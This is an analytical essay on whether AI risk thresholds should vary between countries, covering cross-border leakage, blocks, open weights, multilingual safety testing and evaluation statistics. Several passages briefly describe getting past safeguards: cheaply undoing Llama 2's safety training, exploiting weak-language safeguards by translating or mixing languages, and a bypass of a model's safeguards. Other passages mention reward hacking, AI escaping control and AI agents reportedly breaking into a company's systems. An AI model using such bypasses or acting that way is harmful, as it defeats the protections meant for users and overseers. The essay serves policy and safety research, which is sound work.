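If a stronger model raises B's figure to 20, the tolerable leakage falls to one twentieth. A might still admit that model if A's better defenses kept A's figure below 1.0.

| Leakage | Harm to B, first model | Harm to B, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 16 |

Once leakage exceeds the tolerable share, B can stay within its limit only if A also refuses the model. Separate decisions must then match the result of the single threshold B requires. The two thresholds are equal only when leakage is 1. At a leakage of 0.8, A could still admit a model that would cause harm of up to 1.25 in B under full release, while B would admit nothing above 1.0.

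Leakage also accumulates across countries. If ten countries admit the first model and each adds 0.08 to B's leakage, B suffers harm of 1.6, although each decision alone would cause only 0.16.

### Harms that stay and harms that travel

Bad medical advice mostly harms the patient who receives it, so if clinics in B are blocked from using a model, leakage is roughly the share of use that continues anyway. A pathogen could come from a laboratory anywhere and spread to every country. A block in B might stop some local cybercriminals but not foreign ones.

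Let $\lambda$ be the share of B's harm under full release that comes from use inside B. Let $e$ be the share of that local harm that continues despite a block, and $t$ the share of harm from use elsewhere that continues. Then

$$\ell_B = \lambda e + (1-\lambda)\,t.$$

If the model stays available everywhere else, $t$ is 1. The values in the table are invented, and $e$ is higher for the last two harms because criminals have more reason than clinics to get around a block.

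| Harm to B | $\lambda$ | $e$ | Leakage | Harm if $D_B$ is 2.0 | Harm if $D_B$ is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Cyberattack | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Pathogen | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 1.95 | 19.5 |

On these figures, B can protect itself from the first model's bad medical advice, but not from the cyberattacks or the pathogen. With the stronger model, the block fails even for medical advice, because a tenth of 20 is 2, which is twice the limit.

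Some local harms eventually spread across borders, as resistant bacteria could if a model led doctors to prescribe too many antibiotics. But the distinction still helps show which remedies a country can use alone. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends studying mental-health harms through gradual rollout, as in clinical trials, and monitoring for vulnerable users. One country could do both. For biological weapons, it calls for research on screening DNA orders worldwide. Low leakage also strengthens Gitau's case for separate medical tests, since a health ministry that keeps a model out of its clinics prevents most of the harm.

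### Blocking a country

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse connections from a country or accounts registered there. In June 2026 the US government demanded something harder when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in every region, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that by 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access.

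The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that compliance is difficult because companies build models into internal tools, products and autonomous agents that send requests automatically. A check at login therefore misses many of the people who use the models.

The episode is only weak evidence against ordinary country blocks, because a connection doesn't reveal someone's nationality and Anthropic acted on the order the day it arrived. A provider with months to prepare could block a location much more easily. Indirect use would still be a problem, since a Kenyan insurer might buy claims software from a British company without knowing which model runs it. Abungu and colleagues' doubt about national blocks also applies, because some people disguise their location or borrow someone else's access.

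The US government wanted to keep foreigners away from an American model, whereas a block meant to protect B keeps the model from people in B but leaves it available to potential attackers in A. Leakage under such a block is therefore probably close to 1 for harms that can spread from A to B, though it could be low for local harms if most hospitals and businesses obey the rules.

### Downloadable weights

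Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a country block does little, because anyone can copy the weights and run them privately, and the developer can't recall them or monitor their use. Leakage is close to 1 for harms that cross borders. For local harms, it depends mainly on whether people in B want the model and can afford the computers to run it.

Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. They argue that tests of the original model therefore reveal little about altered versions. A regulator in B could carefully assess the published model and still know little about altered copies circulating in the country.

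Open models also limit how long a block on a closed one can help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks and in longer simulated attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, an AI research group, reports in its collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, that by October 2026 a newer open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a different cyber measure. It found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

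Open models can be only a short time behind closed ones and still be much less capable. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, although it was probably the best open model at its release. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, another open model, later beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but remained far behind the leading US models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

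A rough calculation of the lag's effect on B assumes that a block on a closed model works perfectly, that an equally dangerous open model appears six months later, and that harm would otherwise be steady. Over two years, B avoids six months of harm and suffers the other eighteen, so leakage is 0.75. With a four-month lag, it is 0.83. A strict count of marginal risk would assign the later harm to the open model, but B suffers it either way. A common threshold that applied only to closed models would not prevent it either.

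Delay still has some value. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A country whose defenders lack that access can do less with the same delay.

### Access by vetted user

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their most dangerous cyber functions by user more than by country. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and offered Mythos 5 to a much smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted. OpenAI introduced a cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for partners to test (Arora, 2026, *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries*).

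Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would get access once they met security requirements. Anthropic also planned to expand a verification program that would give many more organizations Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks.

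Vetting users can reduce harms that cross borders. A hospital in Nairobi could get access while a criminal in London could not, and B would benefit from the criminal's exclusion even though he lives outside B. In the cyberattack row above, if vetting removed nine-tenths of the harm from use both inside and outside B, leakage would fall from 0.8 to 0.1. That would be low enough for the first model, but twice what B could tolerate from the stronger one.

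These programs do little to prevent honest mistakes, since a vetted clinic can still act on bad advice. They also rely on safeguards that keep everyone else from using the restricted functions. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it knew of no developer that yet had safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level abilities to the public. It released Fable 5 about a week later. The government's order came after a reported way around that model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and did not think it justified a recall.

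### What a public system of tiers would need

Toh and Jain propose that public bodies decide who may use which AI systems. Their framework, MAIAM, has three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and contains systems with deliberately limited capabilities, which anyone may download or use anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, and requires registration and identity checks that become stricter as capabilities increase. Tier 3 covers models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organizations could use these models, and the operator would record their access and could revoke it. Developers could not publish the weights. A separate ceiling on capability would rule out some systems altogether.

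A system's tier depends on four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose together with evidence of safety. The system goes into the highest tier that any of them indicates, so a developer couldn't put a highly autonomous agent in the first tier just by calling it educational.

Country isn't one of the four measures, but the proposal could account for it. A regulating body would choose the maximum risk it tolerates and allow the broadest access that keeps estimated risk below that level. A national body could use an estimate based on its own hospitals and power grid, which would make access context-specific. Toh and Jain do not propose this, and leakage would limit how much countries' access rules could differ. If Kenya placed a model in Tier 3 but another country placed it in Tier 2 and allowed open weights, Kenyans could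 download it. Countries would have to agree on which weights developers may publish, though they could still set different terms for hosted access.

They would also need to stop the tiers from drifting. If "at or near the frontier" meant close to the best model of the day, the boundary would rise with each generation. A model capable of hacking weakly defended hospitals could then move down to a tier that allows open weights just because newer models had surpassed it. Toh and Jain want tests of dangerous abilities to count most in setting the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3, which would help if the pass mark stayed fixed.

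Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to run the system, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found no such institutes in the African states it measured. At the international level, Toh and Jain suggest a standards body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules of the Internet. That comparison is too optimistic, because a developer can gain customers by ignoring an access tier. Companies have a commercial reason to follow Internet standards, by contrast, since their products must work with everyone else's.

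Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights leak and that some developers will publish them regardless. They expect their system to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it. They don't quantify the tolerated risk or how much each control would reduce harm, so it is unclear whether the tiers would bring leakage down to the half that B can tolerate in the first case, let alone the twentieth in the second.

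### When refusal also keeps out defensive tools

Defenders can use a cyber-capable model to find and fix the same flaws that attackers would exploit. By June 2026, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* reports that those partners were mostly American, and that banks, regulators and governments elsewhere asked for access or for briefings on the model's findings. Citing the *Financial Times*, it names 14 countries in the June expansion: India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight in Europe. None is in Africa or Latin America, but the list may be incomplete because Anthropic said "more than 15 countries" without naming them.

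Business Standard's *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI model and why India's inclusion matters?* describes the recipients as allied countries and notes that India belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers worried about these models are stronger working together.

Anthropic estimates that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible while access is limited. But an attack on a utility that serves an entire small country could never affect that many people, much as a disaster there may never reach an absolute harm threshold.

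Poorly defended countries still benefit from other people's access, because many partners maintain software used around the world. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI* reports that Mythos found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. However, Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. People who update late stay exposed for longer. A foreign partner's work also doesn't protect a tax system that a local contractor wrote for one government.

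Open models can fill part of this gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. His objection applies particularly to hospitals with few security staff, which may be unable to use a defensive model even when it is free.

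If a model has defensive uses, refusing it can push leakage above 1. In another invented example, full release causes B 3.0 in attack harm but prevents 1.0 through better defense, so net harm is 2.0, as before. If B refuses the model and 80% of the attack harm continues, B suffers 2.4 and loses the defensive benefit, so its leakage is 2.4/2.0, or 1.2. If B refuses public access but lets vetted hospitals and banks keep the full benefit, its net harm falls to 1.4. That is less than under full release or complete refusal but still above B's limit of 1.0, so B would also need restrictions in A.

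## How much does one model's danger differ between contexts?

Countries lose little by sharing a threshold if a model is about equally dangerous in all of them. That depends on how much $P_c$, the probability of severe loss, varies between contexts when the model's ability stays the same. In the two-country example, each capability level multiplied that probability by ten, so one country's threshold would be a full level lower only if its risk were about ten times the other's. Researchers have measured some differences between languages and between users, mostly for everyday harms such as fraud and bad advice. The evidence on infrastructure, attackers and misalignment is much less direct.

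### Language

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the safeguards of two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, work in ten languages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, ran the test. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Human reviewers then judged whether each answer was relevant and safe.

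Averaged across languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. In every language, both models came within about 10 to 15% of their English results. A gap of that size can mean a large difference in failures. For example, if 90% of a model's answers are acceptable in English and 80% in Malay, Malay speakers get twice as many unacceptable answers. That doubling is still far less than the tenfold difference that moves a threshold by one level in the earlier example.

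Some of the weakest results were in the languages of richer countries. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest overall, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to those prompts only about half the time. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8% for one and 14% for the other. The two models' overall averages differed by 11 percentage points, but in Kiswahili the gap was up to 31 points, depending on the type of harm. A developer that tested only in English could therefore miss how unsafe its model was for Kiswahili speakers.

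These results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. The models are also old. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its account of the exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, in February 2025.

The network later tested AI agents, which can use tools to do things such as send messages or transfer money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two agents did on about 160 simulated tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. One agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. The first agent did better in English overall, but the second did not, and there was no consistent pattern by language across the types of risk.

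An agent could fail a task by doing something dangerous, refusing a harmless request, or using a tool incorrectly. Translation errors also sometimes broke the tools. The results therefore mix safety with competence, so the differences between languages may overstate how much the danger varies.

The same problem probably explains part of a large disagreement about Yoruba, a West African language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful prompts in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports that the same model gave unsafe answers to only 7 of 75. The two studies used different prompts and automated judges, and the first counted all answers in which the model did not refuse, while the second counted only unsafe ones. If the model responded to a request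 for a bomb recipe with meaningless Yoruba, that answer would count toward the first figure even though it wouldn't help anyone build a bomb.

A model can also seem safe in a language because it lacks the ability to produce the harmful output. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so Gaikwad left the copyright prompts out of the results. On the remaining 75 prompts, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The ratio between these rates is very uncertain, because a true English rate of 4% would produce no unsafe answers in 75 attempts about one time in twenty. Software translated the prompts and labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers.

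Gaikwad contrasts this 9.3% with a jailbreak rate of 79% that other researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023, and suggests that safety training has since reduced the gap. That may be right, but the two tests used different models and methods. Gaikwad also cites a finding of up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single-turn English ones, but that figure does not isolate the effect of language.

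Weak safeguards in one language can enable deliberate misuse far beyond the places where people speak it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) lists ways to exploit such gaps, including translating a request, mixing languages in one prompt and writing in a different script. Someone in Manchester can use a translator to submit a request in Yoruba. If this works, the model is easier to misuse everywhere, so a developer should judge its safeguards by the language in which they are weakest. Language differences therefore support local thresholds mainly for harm to honest users, who may not be able to ask in another language.

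The medical mistranslations that Orembo took from the UN's scientific panel are an example of such harm. Digital Trends, summarizing a report by the news site Rest of World, describes the same error in Tigrinya, a language spoken mainly in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and confused smallpox with syphilis. These examples show how serious an error can be, but not how often errors happen or whether a current frontier model would make them. To set a limit, a health ministry would need error rates, ideally for sentences its own clinics use.

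### Users

People who speak the same language in the same country can also face very different risks from the same answer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested health and personal finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They prepared 48 questions inspired by Reddit posts, and professionals in each field invented profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable person might be heavily in debt, chronically ill and isolated. Another AI model scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without seeing a profile and once with one.

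Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, which the scale defines as safe. The same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. For users with medium vulnerability, health advice scored about a point lower than it did without a profile, while financial advice scored about the same.

Users might reduce this risk by telling the model about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts to each question, such as the user's income or debts, and collected new answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the scores the judge gave without a profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those that ordinary users said they would be likely to mention, partly because the two lists mostly overlapped.

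No human experts checked these scores. The judge may have marked answers down partly because the profile made the person's problems obvious, and a two-point drop on this scale cannot be converted into a probability of harm. Still, scores fell for all three models and both subjects, and the drop is plausible. For example, advice to stop taking a drug for a week is riskier for someone with a serious illness and no doctor.

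The study complicates the case for national thresholds. All the professionals lived in the United States, so the differences they described could all exist within one country. A threshold based on the average American would not protect the most vulnerable Americans. A developer could do more for vulnerable users in any country by having the model ask about health or debts before it gives advice.

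A comparable problem in medicine has been measured in real patients. Gaikwad cites a 2020 study of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers had calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. The devices gave normal readings despite dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In this case, the best remedy is to test and correct the device for everyone, because a separate safety limit for each group would leave the faulty readings in place.

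### Infrastructure

Countries differ greatly in health care and electricity, but the available figures do not measure how much more harm a model would cause because of these differences. Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, is short of health workers and reliable electricity. Fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works all or most of the time. Ireri and colleagues report that Africa also has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, most of them caused by infectious diseases.

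In an epidemic, these weaknesses would all tend to increase deaths, but we can't tell from them by how much. A country with a third of the staff it needs would not necessarily have three times the deaths, because deaths also depend on whether doctors can treat the disease, how old the population is and how quickly people change their behavior.

Low electricity figures can mean either more or less harm from an attack on a power grid. A city hospital that depends on the grid and has no generator could lose patients within hours, while a rural clinic that already lacks reliable power would be less affected. In the terms used earlier, the clinic is more vulnerable but less exposed. An AI evaluator who treated every low electricity figure as a sign of greater cyber risk would sometimes mistake a lower risk for a higher one.

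Ireri and colleagues also distinguish services whose loss harms people directly, such as emergency care, from services whose failure causes other services to fail. They argue that many African systems are critical in both ways and operate under heavier constraints than systems in the places where developers test models. This is plausible for a town where one power line supplies both the water pumps and the only clinic. But rich countries have tightly connected systems too, with payments, transport and hospitals relying on the same networks. Which country would suffer more also depends on spare capacity and repair crews.

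A real attack would be better evidence than any of these indicators. In 2022, ransomware attacks disrupted government services across Costa Rica, which showed that criminals can seriously harm a small state through its computers. But even a precise estimate of the loss as a share of GDP would not measure the effect of weak defenses, because any given loss is a larger share of a smaller economy. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare similar attacks on countries with similar economies but different defenses.

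### Attackers

Places with weak defenses may also have fewer people with the skills and equipment to carry out an attack. Weak defenses raise the damage from each attack, but having fewer capable attackers reduces the number of attacks, so the two effects can cancel out.

Suppose that 100 people in a well-protected country can carry out a certain attack, and each attack kills an average of 0.1 people. In a poorly protected country, only 5 people can do it, but each attack kills 2. If each person attacks once a year, the expected number of deaths is 10 a year in both countries. The table shows how these numbers change when a model becomes available. All the numbers are invented.

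| Effect of the model | Extra attacks, well protected | Extra attacks, poorly protected | Extra deaths, well protected | Extra deaths, poorly protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts attack twice as often | 100 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 novices in each country can now attack | 50 | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| The same novices also need scarce equipment | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A model that only saves experts time adds the same expected harm in both countries, but one that replaces expertise adds 20 times as much in the poorly protected country as in the other, because it removes the shortage of experts that had kept attacks rare there. If the attack also requires equipment that few people there can get, most of the difference disappears.

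Differences in danger between countries can therefore grow suddenly as models improve, even if the countries' hospitals and networks stay the same. They are likely to grow more for cyberattacks, which need little more than a computer and a connection, than for biological weapons, which also require materials and laboratory work. Foreign attackers further weaken the protection that local scarcity provides.

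"Uplift" is the improvement that a model gives a user. Hong and colleagues measured it in a randomized biology trial published in February 2026, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025. Trials like this compare people who have a model with a group who don't, so the measured uplift depends on what the comparison group can already do.

Suppose 9% of novices complete a task with a model. If 6% of a comparison group complete it using ordinary websites, the model's uplift is 3 percentage points. If the comparison group has no internet access and only 2% complete it, the uplift is 7 points. Trained biologists might improve from 40% to 50% with the same model, which would be the largest gain in percentage points but the smallest in proportion. A developer could truthfully report any of these results for the model.

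Most of the difference between the rows of the table comes from factors that a laboratory trial can't show: how many people in another country would want to cause harm, whether they could obtain the equipment, whether the police would notice, and how many people would die if an attack succeeded. Repeating a trial in Lagos would show whether novices there gain more or less from a model, but that is only one part of $P_c$.

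The assumption that vulnerable places have few attackers is also doubtful in conflict zones. Ireri and colleagues expect misuse to be more likely there, because many potential attackers are active and few institutions can stop them. They also argue that weak states make it easier for attackers to obtain and use dangerous capabilities.

Incitement needs little skill or equipment. A model could write messages that play on local ethnic tensions, and people could spread them by radio or text message in areas where almost no one uses AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* describes accounts, later banned by OpenAI, that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election. It also reports that false information during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo led some people to refuse treatment and others to attack health workers. A false rumor about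 a clinic can be much more dangerous during an outbreak in a divided region than in a calm one. These cases are good reasons to expect a model's danger to differ greatly between contexts, but they don't include an estimate of how many additional deaths AI would cause.

### Misalignment

A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what people intended. Ireri and colleagues ask whether Africa has its own forms of misalignment and conclude that it does not. They divide model training into three parts and argue that none contains a distinctly African mechanism.

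Optimization, the process of adjusting a model until it scores well on some measure, uses the same mathematics wherever the model is used. A model may find a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Most developers also use the same few architectures, the structures that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. With any of these, a model can learn the wrong goal if that goal matched the right one during training. For instance, a model trained to recommend the best treatment might learn to recommend the most common one if the two nearly always coincided in its training data.

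The third part is data, where countries clearly differ. Ireri and colleagues respond that all human data, including African data, comes from a single wider range of human behavior, because people everywhere have the same basic needs and abilities. When a model fails on African data, they say, the cause is distributional shift, the general problem of a mismatch between the conditions of training and those of use. They argue that adapting a model with local data doesn't change this, since it alters the model through the same general mechanisms.

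Their argument is convincing about mechanisms such as reward hacking, which doesn't need a separate theory for Kenya. But the third step is weaker than the first two, because developers train models on a limited sample of human data. Ireri and colleagues themselves report that only about 1% of global health data comes from African countries. The training data can therefore contain almost nothing about a clinic that is well within the range of human experience.

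The same mechanism can also be more likely to cause harm in one context than in another. Suppose a medical model follows the wrong goal in 1% of cases where a patient's record is incomplete, and never otherwise. In a hospital where 1% of records are incomplete, the model fails once in 10,000 cases. In one where 40% are incomplete, it fails once in 250, or 40 times as often. If both hospitals allowed at most one failure in 1,000 cases, the model would meet that limit only in the first.

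Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches may have worse consequences in Africa. They add that people there might find it harder to stop a model that is going wrong, because a slow connection could keep a supervisor from controlling an AI agent in time and a power cut could disable an early warning system. They therefore recommend systems that fail safely without constant human attention. A safety test that assumes an alert supervisor with a good connection would miss these problems.

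A flaw that appears only under unusual conditions can also harm people elsewhere. If a model has a dangerous goal that appears only in certain languages or with certain kinds of records, evaluators whose tests omit them may approve the model for worldwide use. Testing it in African clinics could reveal a flaw that would later appear in a British hospital during a computer failure. This supports broader testing under any of the proposed thresholds, but it supports separate thresholds mainly when the harm stays in the place where the model fails.

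Location would matter much less if a system escaped human control and threatened people everywhere, though local conditions might affect where the escape began. Richer countries might hold out longer if their hospitals and power supplies kept working, but it is hard to say how much that would protect them from an AI capable of disabling both.

### Which dangers vary most

The table ranks the main dangers by how much they probably differ between contexts, from most to least. The order is a judgement, because no study has measured all of them on the same scale.

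| Danger | Main reasons it varies | Evidence that it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice and everyday errors | User's health and finances, language, access to a doctor | Direct tests, with scores that experts have not checked |
| Incitement and election manipulation | Political violence, trust in institutions | Individual cases |
| Cyberattack | Defenses, dependence on networks, number of attackers | Indirect, and partly contradictory |
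| Known biological agent | Health care, laboratory equipment | Indirect |
| New pathogen with no treatment | Crowding, basic care | Mostly argument |
| AI system beyond human control | Little, if it could reach everyone | Argument only |

Bad advice comes first in the table because the same sentence can be harmless to one person and deadly to another. The danger can easily differ more than tenfold between users, since some have no illness that the advice could worsen. But most of these harms are too small or too scattered to count as severe losses under developers' frameworks. Among the dangers near the top of the table, incitement could most plausibly kill thousands of people in one country and almost no one in another.

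The two dangers at the bottom vary least between contexts, so a common threshold would be nearly as accurate for them as local ones. A single country also could not keep them out by refusing a model. The danger from bad advice varies most, and a country could keep much of it out by refusing a model, so local limits would be useful and reasonably effective.

Cyberattacks are the hardest case. A country's risk could be far above or below the average, depending on how much it relies on computers and how many attackers a model creates. Regulators would sometimes be wrong to assume that poorer countries are always in more danger, but they might be wrong more often if they assumed that all countries were in equal danger, especially once models can supply the skills that attackers lack.

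## Can local thresholds be measured and still compared?

A country that sets its own threshold must be able to tell whether a model meets it there. The result should also be comparable with results from other countries. Both are hard when failures are rare and tests cover many languages.

### How many trials each context needs

Suppose a health ministry will accept a model only if it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of cases. Testers ask it $n$ questions and find no dangerous answers. If $p$ is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

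$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The ministry therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure. Testing fifty contexts this way would take 15,000 trials, or 150,000 if the limit were 0.1%.

Vulnerable places need bigger tests because they can tolerate fewer failures. In the earlier example of a simulated hospital network, country A could accept a break-in rate of 4%, which takes 75 trials without a break-in to show. Country B could accept only 0.4%, which takes 750. But A and B could share one run of 750 trials, since the simulated network is the same for both. Testers have to repeat the trials only where the model itself may behave differently, for example in another language.

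A test that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable models. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has a tenth of the failure rate the ministry allows, yet it would fail at least once in 300 trials about 26% of the time. The ministry could instead run about 630 trials and allow up to two failures. This would protect patients equally well against a model at the 1% limit, but reject the safer model only about 3% of the time. Testing fifty contexts this way would take about 31,500 trials.

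Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If fifty contexts are all safe and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging one, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

On average, two or three countries would refuse a model that was safe for them.

Testers could repeat the test with new questions in every context that fails, and count a context as unsafe only if it fails twice. This would cut the chance of at least one false alarm to about 12% and add few trials. However, if one test catches an unsafe context 80% of the time, requiring two failures would catch it only 64% of the time.

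Testing more contexts also raises the chance of a mistaken approval. If the model's true failure rate were exactly 1% in all fifty contexts, each would have a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test, so at least one would probably pass. Keeping the chance of any mistaken approval to 5% would take about 690 trials without a failure in each context, or more than 34,000 in total.

Ranking two contexts by failure rate can take more trials than approving a model in either one. If a model fails 2% of the time in one language and 1% in another, testers need about 2,300 trials in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

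### What pooling can save

If a model failed equally often in every context, testers could pool the results, and six trials in each of fifty contexts would be enough to support the 1% limit. But they usually run local tests because they don't know whether its failure rates are equal. Suppose they run 300 trials per context and find no failures in 49 contexts and 30 in the last. The pooled failure rate is 0.2%, well under the limit, but people in the last context get a dangerous answer one time in ten.

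In the small test by Gaikwad described earlier, the model gave between five and eight unsafe answers to 75 prompts in each of the five languages other than English. Five in 75 is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 15%, and eight in 75 with about 5% to 20%. These ranges overlap too much to rank the five languages. Pooling all 375 answers doesn't rank them either, but it narrows the range for the group to roughly 7% to 13%, which is enough to distinguish it from English, where the model gave no unsafe answers.

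Even the pooled range is probably too narrow, because Gaikwad translated the same 75 prompts into every language. A request that gets past a model's safeguards in Swahili may well do so in Bengali too, so the 375 answers contain less information than 375 unrelated trials would.

Statisticians can also pool partially, by estimating each context's rate from a mixture of its own results and the group average. This helps when a context resembles the others, but it can hide one that differs from them. Suppose the group average is 1% and a newly tested context has 5 failures in 50 trials. If the statistician gives the average as much weight as 200 trials, the estimate falls from 10% to 2.8%. Partial pooling is therefore least reliable for an unusually vulnerable context with little data.

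### When equal scores don't mean equal safety

A test has measurement invariance if equally safe behavior gets the same expected score in every context. Translating a test can break this property by making some requests clearer or more confusing. A model that misunderstands a request for help with a crime may seem safe, even though it would have given a harmful answer to a clearer translation.

The multilingual test that Vij and colleagues describe was an attempt to judge ten languages on one scale. It started from 699 English prompts, 400 of them from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The institutes chose AILuminate partly because MLCommons had thoroughly documented how it designed the prompts and what counts as an acceptable answer. They used a mix of human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. For some languages, they translated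 only part of the set. The AILuminate prompts covered four kinds of harm, with 100 prompts each. Even a perfect score on one kind would therefore only have shown that the failure rate was below about 3%.

The Cantonese test shows how a prompt's meaning can change. Canada's institute translated the prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some requests meant to test misuse no longer tested it. Cantonese scores from Hong Kong and Toronto could therefore differ even if the model gave the same answers.

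Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and literary references to each culture instead of translating literally. This makes a test more realistic but makes it harder to know whether two versions are equally difficult. One compromise would be a common core of questions plus a local set. Countries would compare results only on the core and use both sets for their own thresholds.

Grading each language against a reference model would remove some of the difference in difficulty, but the grade would then measure performance relative to the reference instead of how often a model fails. Suppose the reference model fails 2% of the time in English and 10% in Telugu. A model that fails half as often as the reference would get the same grade in both languages, even though it fails 1% of the time in English and 5% in Telugu. The grades could rank models within a language, but they could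 not show that Telugu speakers were as safe as English speakers.

### Graders that miss more in some languages

Large tests usually need an automated grader, which is often another AI model. Vij and colleagues compared one such grader with human reviewers and found that they disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Disagreement was also above 5% in Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or lower in the other four languages, including Kiswahili. Some reviewers changed their minds on a second reading, so not every disagreement was the grader's mistake.

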